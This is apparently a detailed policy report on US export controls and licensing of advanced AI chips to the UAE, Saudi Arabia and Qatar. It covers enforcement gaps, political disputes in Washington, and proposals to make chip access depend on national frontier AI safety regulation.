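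Park gives several possible reasons why Saudi Arabia has narrower access than the UAE. One is their different defence status. Only the UAE and India are Major Defense Partners, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Major Non-NATO Allies. Another is compliance. US officials know how the UAE's export controls work and have an officer there, but it is unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement.

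Ties with China do not clearly explain the difference. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and Emirati state funds such as Mubadala still invest in China.

Saudi Arabia may also be at an earlier stage. The UAE agreed its AI framework with the United States in May 2025, and BIS took 14 months to turn it into a rule. Saudi Arabia signed an AI memorandum six months after the UAE, so at the same pace its rule would arrive around January 2027. However, BIS has not promised one, and Park warns against putting much weight on timing.

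### Qatar: up to 300,000 chips through 2028

On 23 November 2026 the US government announced a much larger allowance for Qatar. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), it has agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028:

- up to 100,000 for QAI;
- up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate.

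The total is more than eight times what either G42 or Humain could buy under its 2025 authorisation. *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) makes the same comparison. But the UAE is no longer limited to its 2025 allowance. BIS has published no limit on what G42 and Core42 may import while their exemption lasts, so the UAE still has wider access than Qatar.

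QAI gets a third of the Qatari total, a larger share than the roughly 20% once reported for G42 in the US-UAE agreement. That third is about as many chips as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, so QAI could have enough hardware to train a frontier model if it bought its full share and put the chips in one place.

The deal is a promise to authorise exports but does not change Qatar's country group or create a list of exempt recipients. If QAI orders the 100 racks, the exporter still needs authorisation, and the racks use up about 7% of QAI's share. If Microsoft orders them for a data centre it runs in Qatar, they count against the 200,000 instead.

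The Commerce Department counted Qatar's allowance in "advanced chips", without publicly specifying a model, but measured G42's and Humain's in GB300 equivalents. The choice of model could make a large difference, since 300,000 H200s have a combined TPP of 4.8 billion and the same number of Blackwell Ultras have 18 billion. If the confidential terms also count only chips, Qatar will get more computing power the longer it waits for new generations.

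Qatar does not yet have enough data-centre capacity for most of the chips. At Humain's 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip, the full allowance of 300,000 would need about 700 to 1,000 MW. At the latest count, Qatar had only 51.2 MW of data centres under construction for all uses. It would need at least 13 times that capacity by the end of 2028 to use the full allowance.

Qatar's commerce ministry described the agreement as a way to obtain advanced technology and encourage investment in both directions, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*. The Qatari state news agency mentioned no financial commitments, sites or timetable.

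### The limit on computing for companies from embargoed countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they had trouble importing. The new rule is meant to close this route, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

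Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to "restricted companies". These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country in group D:5. The group includes Iraq, Lebanon and Libya as well as China, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule could therefore also affect Gulf data centres' business with neighbouring countries.

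An H100 or H200 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so the threshold equals about 750 of either chip:

**12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750**

The limit is equivalent to 200 Blackwell Ultra chips, or 0.2% of the number expected in the first phase of Stargate UAE. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice that much computing power each year without a licence.

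Still, 750 H100s are enough to run trained models for many users and to train modest ones. At full 8-bit speed, they would take about 77 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, though real training would take considerably longer. The EU presumes that a model trained with more computation than this poses systemic risk.

The rule has several provisions against workarounds:

- An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites, because BIS adds up "linked data centers" that work as one.
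- The exporter has to look beyond the direct customer. A licence may be necessary if an American or Emirati company rents the chips to train models for a restricted company, or to provide models to one.
- If a data centre refuses to supply enough information about its customers, or cannot, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use.
- American operators get no exemption, and neither do data centres in allied countries.

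The limit still applies after delivery. Suppose Humain installs its 100 racks in January and in June agrees to rent three of them to the Saudi subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those three racks total just under 13 million TPP, so Humain needs a licence before it starts the service. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though no chip moves. Two racks, with 8.6 million TPP, would be below the threshold if Humain had no other restricted customers.

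National Law Review explains that exporters must warn recipients about this duty when they ship without a licence. Exporters should also keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. For G42 and Humain, those checks are now part of buying chips, because suppliers cannot safely ship without the information.

Data centres that already provided this much computing to restricted companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this requirement as separate from the duty on new shipments. No public list shows which Gulf data centres, if any, the requirement affects.

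BIS reviews all these applications case by case, so exceeding the threshold does not automatically lead to refusal. It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products or videos to show a user, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption would allow a Chinese online shop to rent more than 750 H100s in Dubai to rank its products, but not to run a chatbot, because it excludes systems that generate new content.

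An older restriction has no TPP threshold. BIS maintains that exporters have always needed a licence if a restricted company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. An exporter could therefore need a licence to supply a small data centre that has 300 H100s if a Chinese company rented 200 of them, although the total is far below 12 million TPP.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority to impose all of the November rule. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let it regulate remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If BIS lost a court case over this, its control over the UAE would probably be affected most. BIS could still write limits on Chinese customers into the licences for Humain and QAI, but G42 and Core42 do not currently need licences.

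### Which conditions are public and which are secret

The Commerce Department named a few conditions when it announced the Qatar deal. QAI and the American operators must secure the chips against unauthorised physical and remote access and check who their customers are, and BIS will monitor whether they comply. The department compared these requirements to those in "prior deals with other countries in the region", so the UAE and Saudi authorisations probably contain similar ones. The table shows what the two governments or BIS have published.

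| Condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and remote access | "Rigorous security" in the 2025 authorisation; no standards in the July 2026 rule | "Rigorous security" in the 2025 authorisation | Required by the 2026 deal, without published standards |
| Customer checks | November 2026 rule | November 2026 rule | 2026 deal and November 2026 rule |
| Reporting and monitoring | Reporting under the 2025 authorisation; a BIS officer in the country | Reporting under the 2025 authorisation | Continuing checks by BIS |
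| Investment in the United States | A reason for the July 2026 rule; no amount set as a condition | Promised, but no published link to licences | Encouraged; no amount set as a condition |

The UAE's security conditions are the hardest to determine. The 2025 requirements applied to chips that G42 bought under that authorisation. The July rule does not mention guards, encryption or staff vetting for the chips G42 now imports without a licence. G42 may have promised such measures under the May 2025 framework or directly to BIS, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the published rule.

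Investment is more a political expectation than a published legal condition. In May 2025, Qatar agreed to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. The US Department of Commerce mentioned the partnership when it announced the chip deal, but did not say that Qatar would lose chips if it invested less. Confidential terms could include that condition, and US officials reportedly pressed the UAE over its investment promises while its licences were pending.

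Several other important terms remain secret:

- the text of Humain's licence and of the Qatar agreement;
- the security standards a data centre must meet, and how often BIS inspects it;
- any limits on Chinese staff, suppliers or customers beyond the general rules;
- the penalties for breaking a condition, apart from those already in US export law.

Export licence records are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets a congressional committee chair release them. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power to publish approvals to export nearly 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A similar release for the Gulf could show how many chips BIS has licensed for each company,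 though not how many have arrived.

### Do any of the terms require AI safety measures?

No published term requires a Gulf company to test its models or a Gulf government to pass an AI safety law. The July rule has no such condition for G42 or Core42, and the Commerce Department named none for Humain or Qatar. The November rule regulates access to chips and sets no safety standards for models.

The closest published terms are the security requirements, which also give some protection to the weights of the models in a data centre.

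Secret terms could go further. A promise to pass a frontier AI law would be difficult to hide for long, because the government would eventually have to publish the law. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is known to have a bill. A company's promise to test its models would be easier to keep secret. G42 already has a voluntary framework that commits it to testing, and BIS could have privately asked it to follow that framework.

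## Enforcement of the terms and the dispute in Washington

Critics of chip sales to the Gulf fear that Chinese organisations could obtain the chips, rent their computing power or steal the weights of models that run on them. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of any of this happening at G42 or Humain. But US officials have specific reasons to worry about G42, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to check on it.

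### Diversion of chips

The strongest warning about the UAE came from career staff at the Commerce Department. The administration overrode them when it eased controls in July 2026, according to five people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. A Russian summary of that report, Mail.ru's *решение Трампа о доступе ОАЭ к передовым технологиям США вызвало серьезную обеспокоенность*, says the staff advised against the change in 2025. They regarded the UAE as the main channel for leaks of sensitive US technology in the Middle East. That judgement covers many kinds of goods, so it does not show that anyone has diverted AI chips from the UAE.

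US intelligence agencies have warned that chips sold to G42 could end up with China's military or intelligence services, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats. Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office complained in another letter that the Commerce Department upgraded the UAE without evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had pointed to the UAE's export controls and to its own officer there. These could reduce diversion, but they don't show by how much.

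The best-documented smuggling of AI chips is in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that smuggled chips provide about 22% of China's AI computing power this year, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. In one indictment, US prosecutors allege that a company bought at least $510 million worth of servers and sent them to China. A US officer who went to a warehouse in December 2025 to verify the servers saw dummies instead.

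Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. BIS extended its licence requirement to all four in November. McGuire expects smugglers to move to countries it still does not cover. Most Gulf buyers already need a licence, but G42 and Core42 do not.

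### Remote access by Chinese companies

The clearest problem in the UAE was a gap in the rules. The licences for G42's earlier chips limited how Chinese companies could use them remotely. Just Security pointed out in August that these limits no longer applied once G42 could buy chips without a licence. The November rule introduced a general limit just over four months after the exemption began. Gulf operators do not publish their customer lists, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Chinese company used the gap. Chinese companies had little chance to use it on a very large scale, because Stargate UAE was still under construction.

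Dubai-based Damac provides the Chinese technology company Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing in Malaysia, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Mint. A day after the November rule took effect, Damac's Malaysian arm cancelled a $49 million land purchase there and gave up its deposit. Damac did not comment, so only the timing suggests that the rule played a role. The case is evidence about Gulf companies' customers, but not about chips in the Gulf.

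Chinese companies have rented computing power openly in other countries. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller writes that Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan and that ByteDance has rented capacity in Malaysia. Miller cites an estimate that a fifth of China's AI computing power came from such rentals, while the Institute for Progress cites 24% and ChinaTalk two-fifths.

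### Theft of model weights

US intelligence reportedly learned from intercepted communications that China wanted to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited this in an August 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee published. This is the most specific public evidence for the Gulf, but it concerns China's intentions rather than a known theft.

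According to Mail.ru, Commerce Department staff also warned that G42 relied on unsecured systems that outsiders could access. Mail.ru says G42 was still using Huawei equipment at the time, but *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE's Role in Terrorist War on Iran*, in the hard-line Iranian newspaper Kayhan, says the same Politico report described an earlier dependence on Huawei. Kayhan's version fits better with G42's own account, and the newspaper is hostile to the UAE, so it had no obvious reason to soften the charge.

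G42 said it had removed about $150 million of Huawei equipment and let the US side inspect its data centres and staff, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The $150 million is far less than the $2 billion in Adamson's account of G42's break with China, but her figure is an upper estimate for all Chinese hardware.

According to the same Wall Street Journal report, the CIA sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether the US could trust G42 and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* reports that when US intelligence found possible problems with G42's Chinese links, Gannon hinted at them to Emirati officials so the officials could fix them. Supporters could see this as proof that G42 responds to pressure. Critics said Gannon had grown too close to the Emiratis and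 helped Washington overlook signs of continuing ties to China. Either way, G42's promises alone had not been enough to remove the problems.

Just Security argues that model weights may have been harder to protect since July because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the UAE. American developers still have a strong reason of their own to guard their models there. OpenAI, for instance, would lose valuable property if someone copied its weights from Stargate UAE.

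### How BIS checks compliance

BIS places export control officers at US embassies. They carry out end-use checks, visiting data centres and other sites to verify that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Site owners usually cooperate because BIS can blacklist them, and local governments help because they do not want to lose American business.

BIS had eight such officers worldwide in 2025. According to Mint, the agency expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the president's budget request. One officer is based in the UAE.

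According to the headline of The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026), the chief of BIS enforcement said in July that it is understaffed. Congress has increased funding for officers since 2025. The Commerce Department had asked Congress to raise the BIS budget for fiscal year 2026 from $171 million to $303 million, and the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, supported the request.

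An officer can check a large site only by sampling. The first phase of Stargate UAE should hold about 100,000 Blackwell Ultras, which would fill roughly 1,400 racks. Counting racks can reveal missing chips, but not who is using the rest over a network. To learn that, BIS needs the operator's customer records, and someone has to find out who owns each customer.

BIS also relies on what companies tell it. The 2025 authorisations for G42 and Humain required them to report, and BIS learns from each licence application what a buyer wants and why. G42 and Core42 no longer have to apply, so BIS receives less information about them just as their purchases are likely to grow. McGuire thinks the US government should at least know about any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world.

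Outside audits could fill part of this gap. NDTV reports that Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks during the earlier negotiations. But no audit results are public, and it is unclear whether the checks cover chips that G42 buys under its exemption. The American Security Project wants BIS to state which security and reporting requirements Gulf companies must meet, including US cybersecurity standards.

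Operators that break the November rule could be fined, criminally charged or put on a US trade blacklist. Blacklisting G42 would also disrupt OpenAI and the other American companies at Stargate UAE, so US officials may hesitate. BIS could take the milder step of letting G42's exemption lapse in April 2027 and going back to individual licences.

### The Washington Institute's criticism of the November rule

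The November rule closes important gaps but leaves the Gulf exposed, argues Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, identifies several ways in which China could still benefit:

- A Chinese user could reach the computing power through an intermediary that looks acceptable.
- A contractor could gain access to a data centre's systems without renting any chips.
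- Chinese hardware or software elsewhere in a company's network could connect to the American systems.
- A trusted Gulf partner could give access without knowing it.

The rule handles the first route best, but it still depends on the data centre identifying the customer's real owner. The 12 million TPP threshold does not help against a contractor who copies a model's weights, because copying takes almost no computing power.

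Dent thinks diplomatic assurances about G42 are not enough and wants independent verification of its operations, ownership, partnerships and access to technology. She also thinks it is increasingly hard for Saudi officials to show that they can protect American technology while they continue to work with Chinese technology companies.

Neither the administration nor the companies are known to have answered Dent directly, but both had responded to similar concerns. In July BIS cited the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology" as part of its justification for the country's new status, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. G42 said in early November that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would continue to comply with all applicable requirements, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will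 G42 become a US company?* (2026).

These answers depend on trusting the partner, while Dent is asking for independently verifiable proof. Emirati officials have also indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners. That would give US authorities more control over it, but would not by itself secure the servers or reveal who rents the chips.

McGuire identifies another gap in the rule, which does not apply inside the United States. A Chinese company that cannot rent enough chips in Abu Dhabi could rent them in Virginia. Core42 also has sites in New York and Minneapolis, so on McGuire's reading the new limit would cover its data centres at home but not those in the United States.

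### Who supports Gulf sales and who wants tighter controls

The administration sees exports as a way to keep its partners on American technology and, since the Iran war, also as a reward. After the war began, Emirati officials approached the White House again and pointed to India, which gained better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Emirati forces had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. An American official said this showed the UAE was a reliable ally.

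Military loyalty is a reason to trust a government's intentions, but it is little help in judging whether a data centre can keep out hackers. The Commerce Department's staff and the White House could therefore disagree about the UAE because they are weighing different facts.

The administration is divided. Miller writes that Lutnick had resisted tighter rules on remote access and that the Treasury and National Security Council ended up writing them. Julian Gewirtz, another former White House official, told ChinaTalk that publicly crediting those two bodies was a sign of how little credibility the Commerce Department had. He said President Trump seemed unaware that his administration had just issued a major regulation.

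The Gulf states are large customers for the chip industry, which sells most AI hardware to a few American cloud companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted "sovereign AI", the idea that a state should be able to run and control its own AI systems, and said there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argues that Congress should leave new chip controls out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

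Members of both parties who put competition with China first take the other side. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican chair of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, pressed for new chip controls in November. They agree with the administration that the United States should lead in AI, but doubt that it can spread its chips widely and still keep them from China. Supporters of the sales reply that refusing the Gulf states would push them towards Chinese suppliers.

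### The World Liberty Financial investment

Some Democrats also suspect that an Emirati investment influenced the chip approvals. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, the Abu Dhabi investment vehicle Aryam Investment 1 agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, backs Aryam.

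In a second Emirati transaction, MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, paying with USD1, a World Liberty token meant to keep the value of a dollar. In July 2026, BIS said it would "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, and Warren called for Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

The White House denies any conflict of interest. World Liberty says that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff, the envoy whose family helps run the company, took part in the Aryam deal. Its spokesperson called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

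The timing, Sheikh Tahnoon's role on both sides, and the decision to overrule the Commerce Department's staff are good reasons to investigate. But the UAE had been asking for chips since the Biden administration, which had already created a framework for supplying them under strict conditions. Emirati support in the war and the promised $1.4 trillion of investment could also explain why Trump went further. The public evidence is not enough to separate these motives.

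Congress could learn more through subpoenas and depositions, as the Democratic representative James Walkinshaw suggested in November. In October a shareholder of the cryptocurrency company Circle sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf, although Circle says it did not authorise the case. He argues that the two Emirati transactions violated the Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars US officials from accepting benefits from foreign states without Congress's consent.

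### The AI Overwatch Act, Chip Security Act and MATCH Act

Three bills would tighten US chip controls, but they mainly target China. Only the Chip Security Act would directly change how companies sell chips to the Gulf.

| Bill, as introduced | What it would do | Effect on Gulf sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales | Little direct effect, since the Gulf states are not listed as adversaries |
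| Chip Security Act | Require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to report suspected diversion | Would cover chips for the Gulf |
| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to match US controls on chipmaking equipment for China | No direct effect; could limit the supply of Chinese alternatives |

The Chip Security Act would help BIS most with diversion. If someone moved a server from Riyadh to China, a location check could alert BIS long before an officer visited. The check would not reveal who was using a server that stayed in Riyadh, or whether someone had copied the weights stored on it.

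None of the three is known to have become law by early December 2026. Hancock reported that their supporters were trying in November to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress normally passes every year.

The NDAA was also held up. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version the week before, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Schumer objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the overall level of spending. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version. If Congress does not pass the chip bills before the new session begins in January, their sponsors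 will have to reintroduce them.

### The Nvidia crisis and the midterm elections

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says that an associate from the company Megaspeed reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

The Commerce Department announced the new export rule four days later. The 132-page rule must have taken much longer than four days to write, but the scandal may have helped to get it released. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, thought that officials who wanted a stricter policy had taken advantage of the scandal. Huang returned on 23 November after Trump intervened.

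The Gulf states feared that the scandal would make Washington more cautious about further approvals. The first evidence suggests otherwise, since the Commerce Department announced Qatar's allowance of 300,000 chips on the day Huang returned. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute had told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals were based on agreements between governments and would survive his departure.

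Nvidia could still become more careful. Before Huang's return, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected the company to honour its Gulf contracts but give more attention to end-use checks and announce fewer large deals. The November rule calls for customer checks regardless of who runs Nvidia.

The midterm elections may affect the Gulf more than Huang's brief absence. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, The National reports, and they said before the vote that they would investigate whether the World Liberty investment influenced the chip approvals. Committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony, and some can publish export licence records. But those records would contain less about G42 after July 2026, because its exempt purchases do not need licences.

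Congress will find it harder to stop the sales, because the executive branch issues export licences and Trump could veto a bill that took away the UAE's status. Before the election, Soliman told EnterpriseAM that he could not easily imagine a complete reversal even if Democrats won the House, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. A Just Security article argues, however, that the UAE's status may not be permanent, since the July decision could be vulnerable under a new administration because the United States obtained so little in return.

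The first test will probably be G42's deadline on 6 April, three months into the new Congress. BIS can renew the company's exemption without a vote, but Democrats could use hearings to make the bureau explain its decision and publish the conditions. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead told The National that closer scrutiny could even help the UAE if its data centres proved "extremely safe".

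### Does anyone object to the lack of frontier regulation?

No major camp in Washington is known to have made the Gulf's lack of frontier AI regulation a central objection to the sales. Schumer's and Moolenaar's proposals concern China's access to chips. Warren and the House Democrats object to the security risks and the possible conflict of interest. Dent's demands for verification concern who can access the technology, not how Gulf companies test their models. In 2025, Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* noted that many discussions focused on diversion and Chinese remote access.

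The new Congress may push for tighter AI regulation, but Democrats have not publicly made a Gulf frontier AI law a condition for chips. One reason may be that Gulf companies are not known to train frontier models, while the American companies that will run their models in the Gulf remain subject to some rules at home. Another may be that the United States has no federal frontier AI law, so it would be awkward to demand one from Abu Dhabi.

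*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, suggests that the Saudi and Emirati deals could help the United States shape international AI rules by building governance and technical safeguards into the infrastructure. Washington could do this through contracts with G42 and Humain, without waiting for either country to pass a law.

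## Proposals to make chip access depend on AI safety rules

Several researchers have proposed that a state should receive advanced AI chips only if it regulates frontier AI. No government, including that of the United States, has adopted the idea. It addresses a gap in export controls aimed at China, because a friendly country can import chips legally, guard them well and still let someone use them to build a dangerous model.

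### The relocation argument

If Congress required developers to test frontier models before release and limited the use of AI systems to design the next generation, a company that wanted to go faster could rent a cluster in Abu Dhabi and do the restricted work there. A Gulf government could also start a dangerous project of its own, with no regulator to stop it.

Legislators elsewhere may also write milder rules if they fear that an industry will relocate. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) warns that states may loosen their laws to attract capital and talent. He argues that if lax regulation could lead to a global catastrophe, every state has an interest in strong, uniform minimum rules.

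Countries without AI laws matter most to this argument if they have many chips. A few hundred GPUs are too few to train a frontier model, but the first phase of Stargate UAE should hold about as many chips as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. Chips are also easier to withhold than knowledge. Engineers can take their methods to another country, but a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs has to come from one of a few suppliers.

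The argument is weaker for companies like OpenAI than for new or state-owned developers. To escape Californian and European law, OpenAI would have to cut its ties with California and stop selling in Europe, while G42 or QAI would have much less to give up.

No developer is known to have moved to the Gulf to avoid safety rules, and there is little US federal law to avoid. The incentive to move would grow if the United States regulated frontier AI and the Gulf states did not.

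### Three designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries. O'Keefe's plan would offer states a share of AI's benefits in return for regulation. A November 2025 draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, would put the chips themselves under supervision.

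| | Certification | Chips for Peace | MIRI's treaty draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A new International AI Organization | A new intergovernmental body and other member states | Treaty inspectors, in a coalition that the US and China lead |
| What they check | A country's AI rules and oversight | A country's rules for frontier models and how it applies them | Where large clusters are and what they run |
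| If a state refuses | It loses AI hardware and some export markets | Members cut it off from frontier hardware and software | Members may act against it if it pursues superintelligence |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia today | Would probably fail | Could join, but would have to regulate frontier AI | Would have to register nearly every AI data centre |

### How certification would work

Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, chip access would depend on a country's status:

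1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. The International AI Organization examines whether each country meets them.
3. Participating countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries.
4. They also stop exporting specialised AI hardware to those countries.

The organisation could make the two trade restrictions a requirement for certification. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would then risk losing its own certification, so each member would have a reason to enforce the rules against the others.

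Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries instead of companies or AI projects. Each government would continue to regulate its own developers, and foreign inspectors would not have to approve individual models. Aviation works similarly. A UN agency audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can restrict flights by airlines from countries that fall short.

If the standards resembled the EU's, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would fail them today, since neither is known to have binding rules for frontier models. To pass, each would need a law, a regulator with power over G42 or Humain, and some evidence that the regulator had used that power. G42's voluntary safety framework would not be enough because the organisation would be judging countries rather than individual companies.

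The UAE has responded to this kind of pressure before. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put the country on its "grey list" in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the government strengthened its controls. That is encouraging for the designers of a certification scheme, although money laundering rules did not threaten a project as important to Abu Dhabi as AI.

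The import ban would be much harder to apply than the chip ban. Aramco plans to use Humain's services throughout its operations, so a literal reading of the ban could cover Saudi oil. Few importing countries would refuse the oil because Aramco had used a Saudi model to schedule maintenance. The organisation would have to limit the ban to products in which AI plays a large part, and define what counts as large.

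### How Chips for Peace would work

O'Keefe proposes three commitments that depend on one another. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep non-members from undercutting the agreement.

The safety rules would be narrow. Developers would test each model for specific dangerous capabilities before deploying it. If a model had no dangerous capabilities that contributed to large-scale risks, the agreement would leave its regulation to national governments. A more dangerous model would need safeguards or tighter limits on its release. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing, which would leave most AI businesses unaffected.

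An international body would set the standards, and members would write them into national law. The body's experts would conduct inspections, members would review one another, and powerful states would use intelligence and diplomacy to find violations. A state that persistently failed to meet the standards could be expelled and lose its supply of chips.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia could join if they accepted the rules. O'Keefe expects America's democratic allies to form the core, but he would open membership to most willing states and does not settle whether to limit it to democracies. Monitoring would be fairly simple in the Gulf, where a few companies own most of the planned computing power. But governments control those companies, and O'Keefe says the plan probably works best when private companies do most frontier development. He also worries that states will be lenient towards their national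 champions.

The benefits he proposes are also a poor fit for the Gulf. They include subsidised access to models, computing power reserved for running them, help adapting them to local needs, and cash. These could matter a great deal to a poor country, but the UAE can pay for them. Secure access to chips would be worth more, particularly to Humain, which now depends on licences that BIS can revoke.

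Expulsion would also have limited effect on a country that had already built its clusters. O'Keefe recognises that a member could take the shared chips and model weights and then leave. Cutting off new shipments would not disable 100,000 GPUs already installed in Abu Dhabi, though they would fall behind newer chips. Hardware that blocks forbidden uses could help, but he treats it as speculative.

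### Treaties that register or cap chips

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty covering any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Owners would have to declare these clusters and keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but people could continue to use existing models.

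Both limits are very low compared with the Gulf's plans. Seven Blackwell Ultra chips would exceed the first limit, and one GB300 rack has about eleven times that limit's computing power. At full 8-bit speed, the first phase of Stargate UAE could reach the training limit in 33 minutes.

The limit would affect Gulf developers as well as OpenAI. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 180B, from 2023, has 180 billion weights and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token:

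**6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴**

That is almost four times the proposed limit, for a model that nobody would now call frontier.

Under this treaty, a Gulf state could not gain permission for large training runs by passing a good AI law, because the ban would also apply in the United States. The UAE could still run data centres for customers who use existing models. It would lose the option of training a frontier model, though its companies are not currently training one.

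*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder draft, which would require oversight of models that use more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model, its security and the developer's governance, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. A Gulf company could therefore train a large model if it passed the audits. This is closer to the original idea of access in return for safety, but it would place requirements on the developer as well as its government.

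Either treaty would need a way to verify what chips are doing without exposing commercial or military secrets. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the United States to speed up work on technology that would let governments that distrust each other check an agreement. Inspectors can already count racks, but it is harder to prove that a rack is only running a finished model.

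### What Amodei's essays ask

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most prominent recent proposal for slowing frontier AI. It has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

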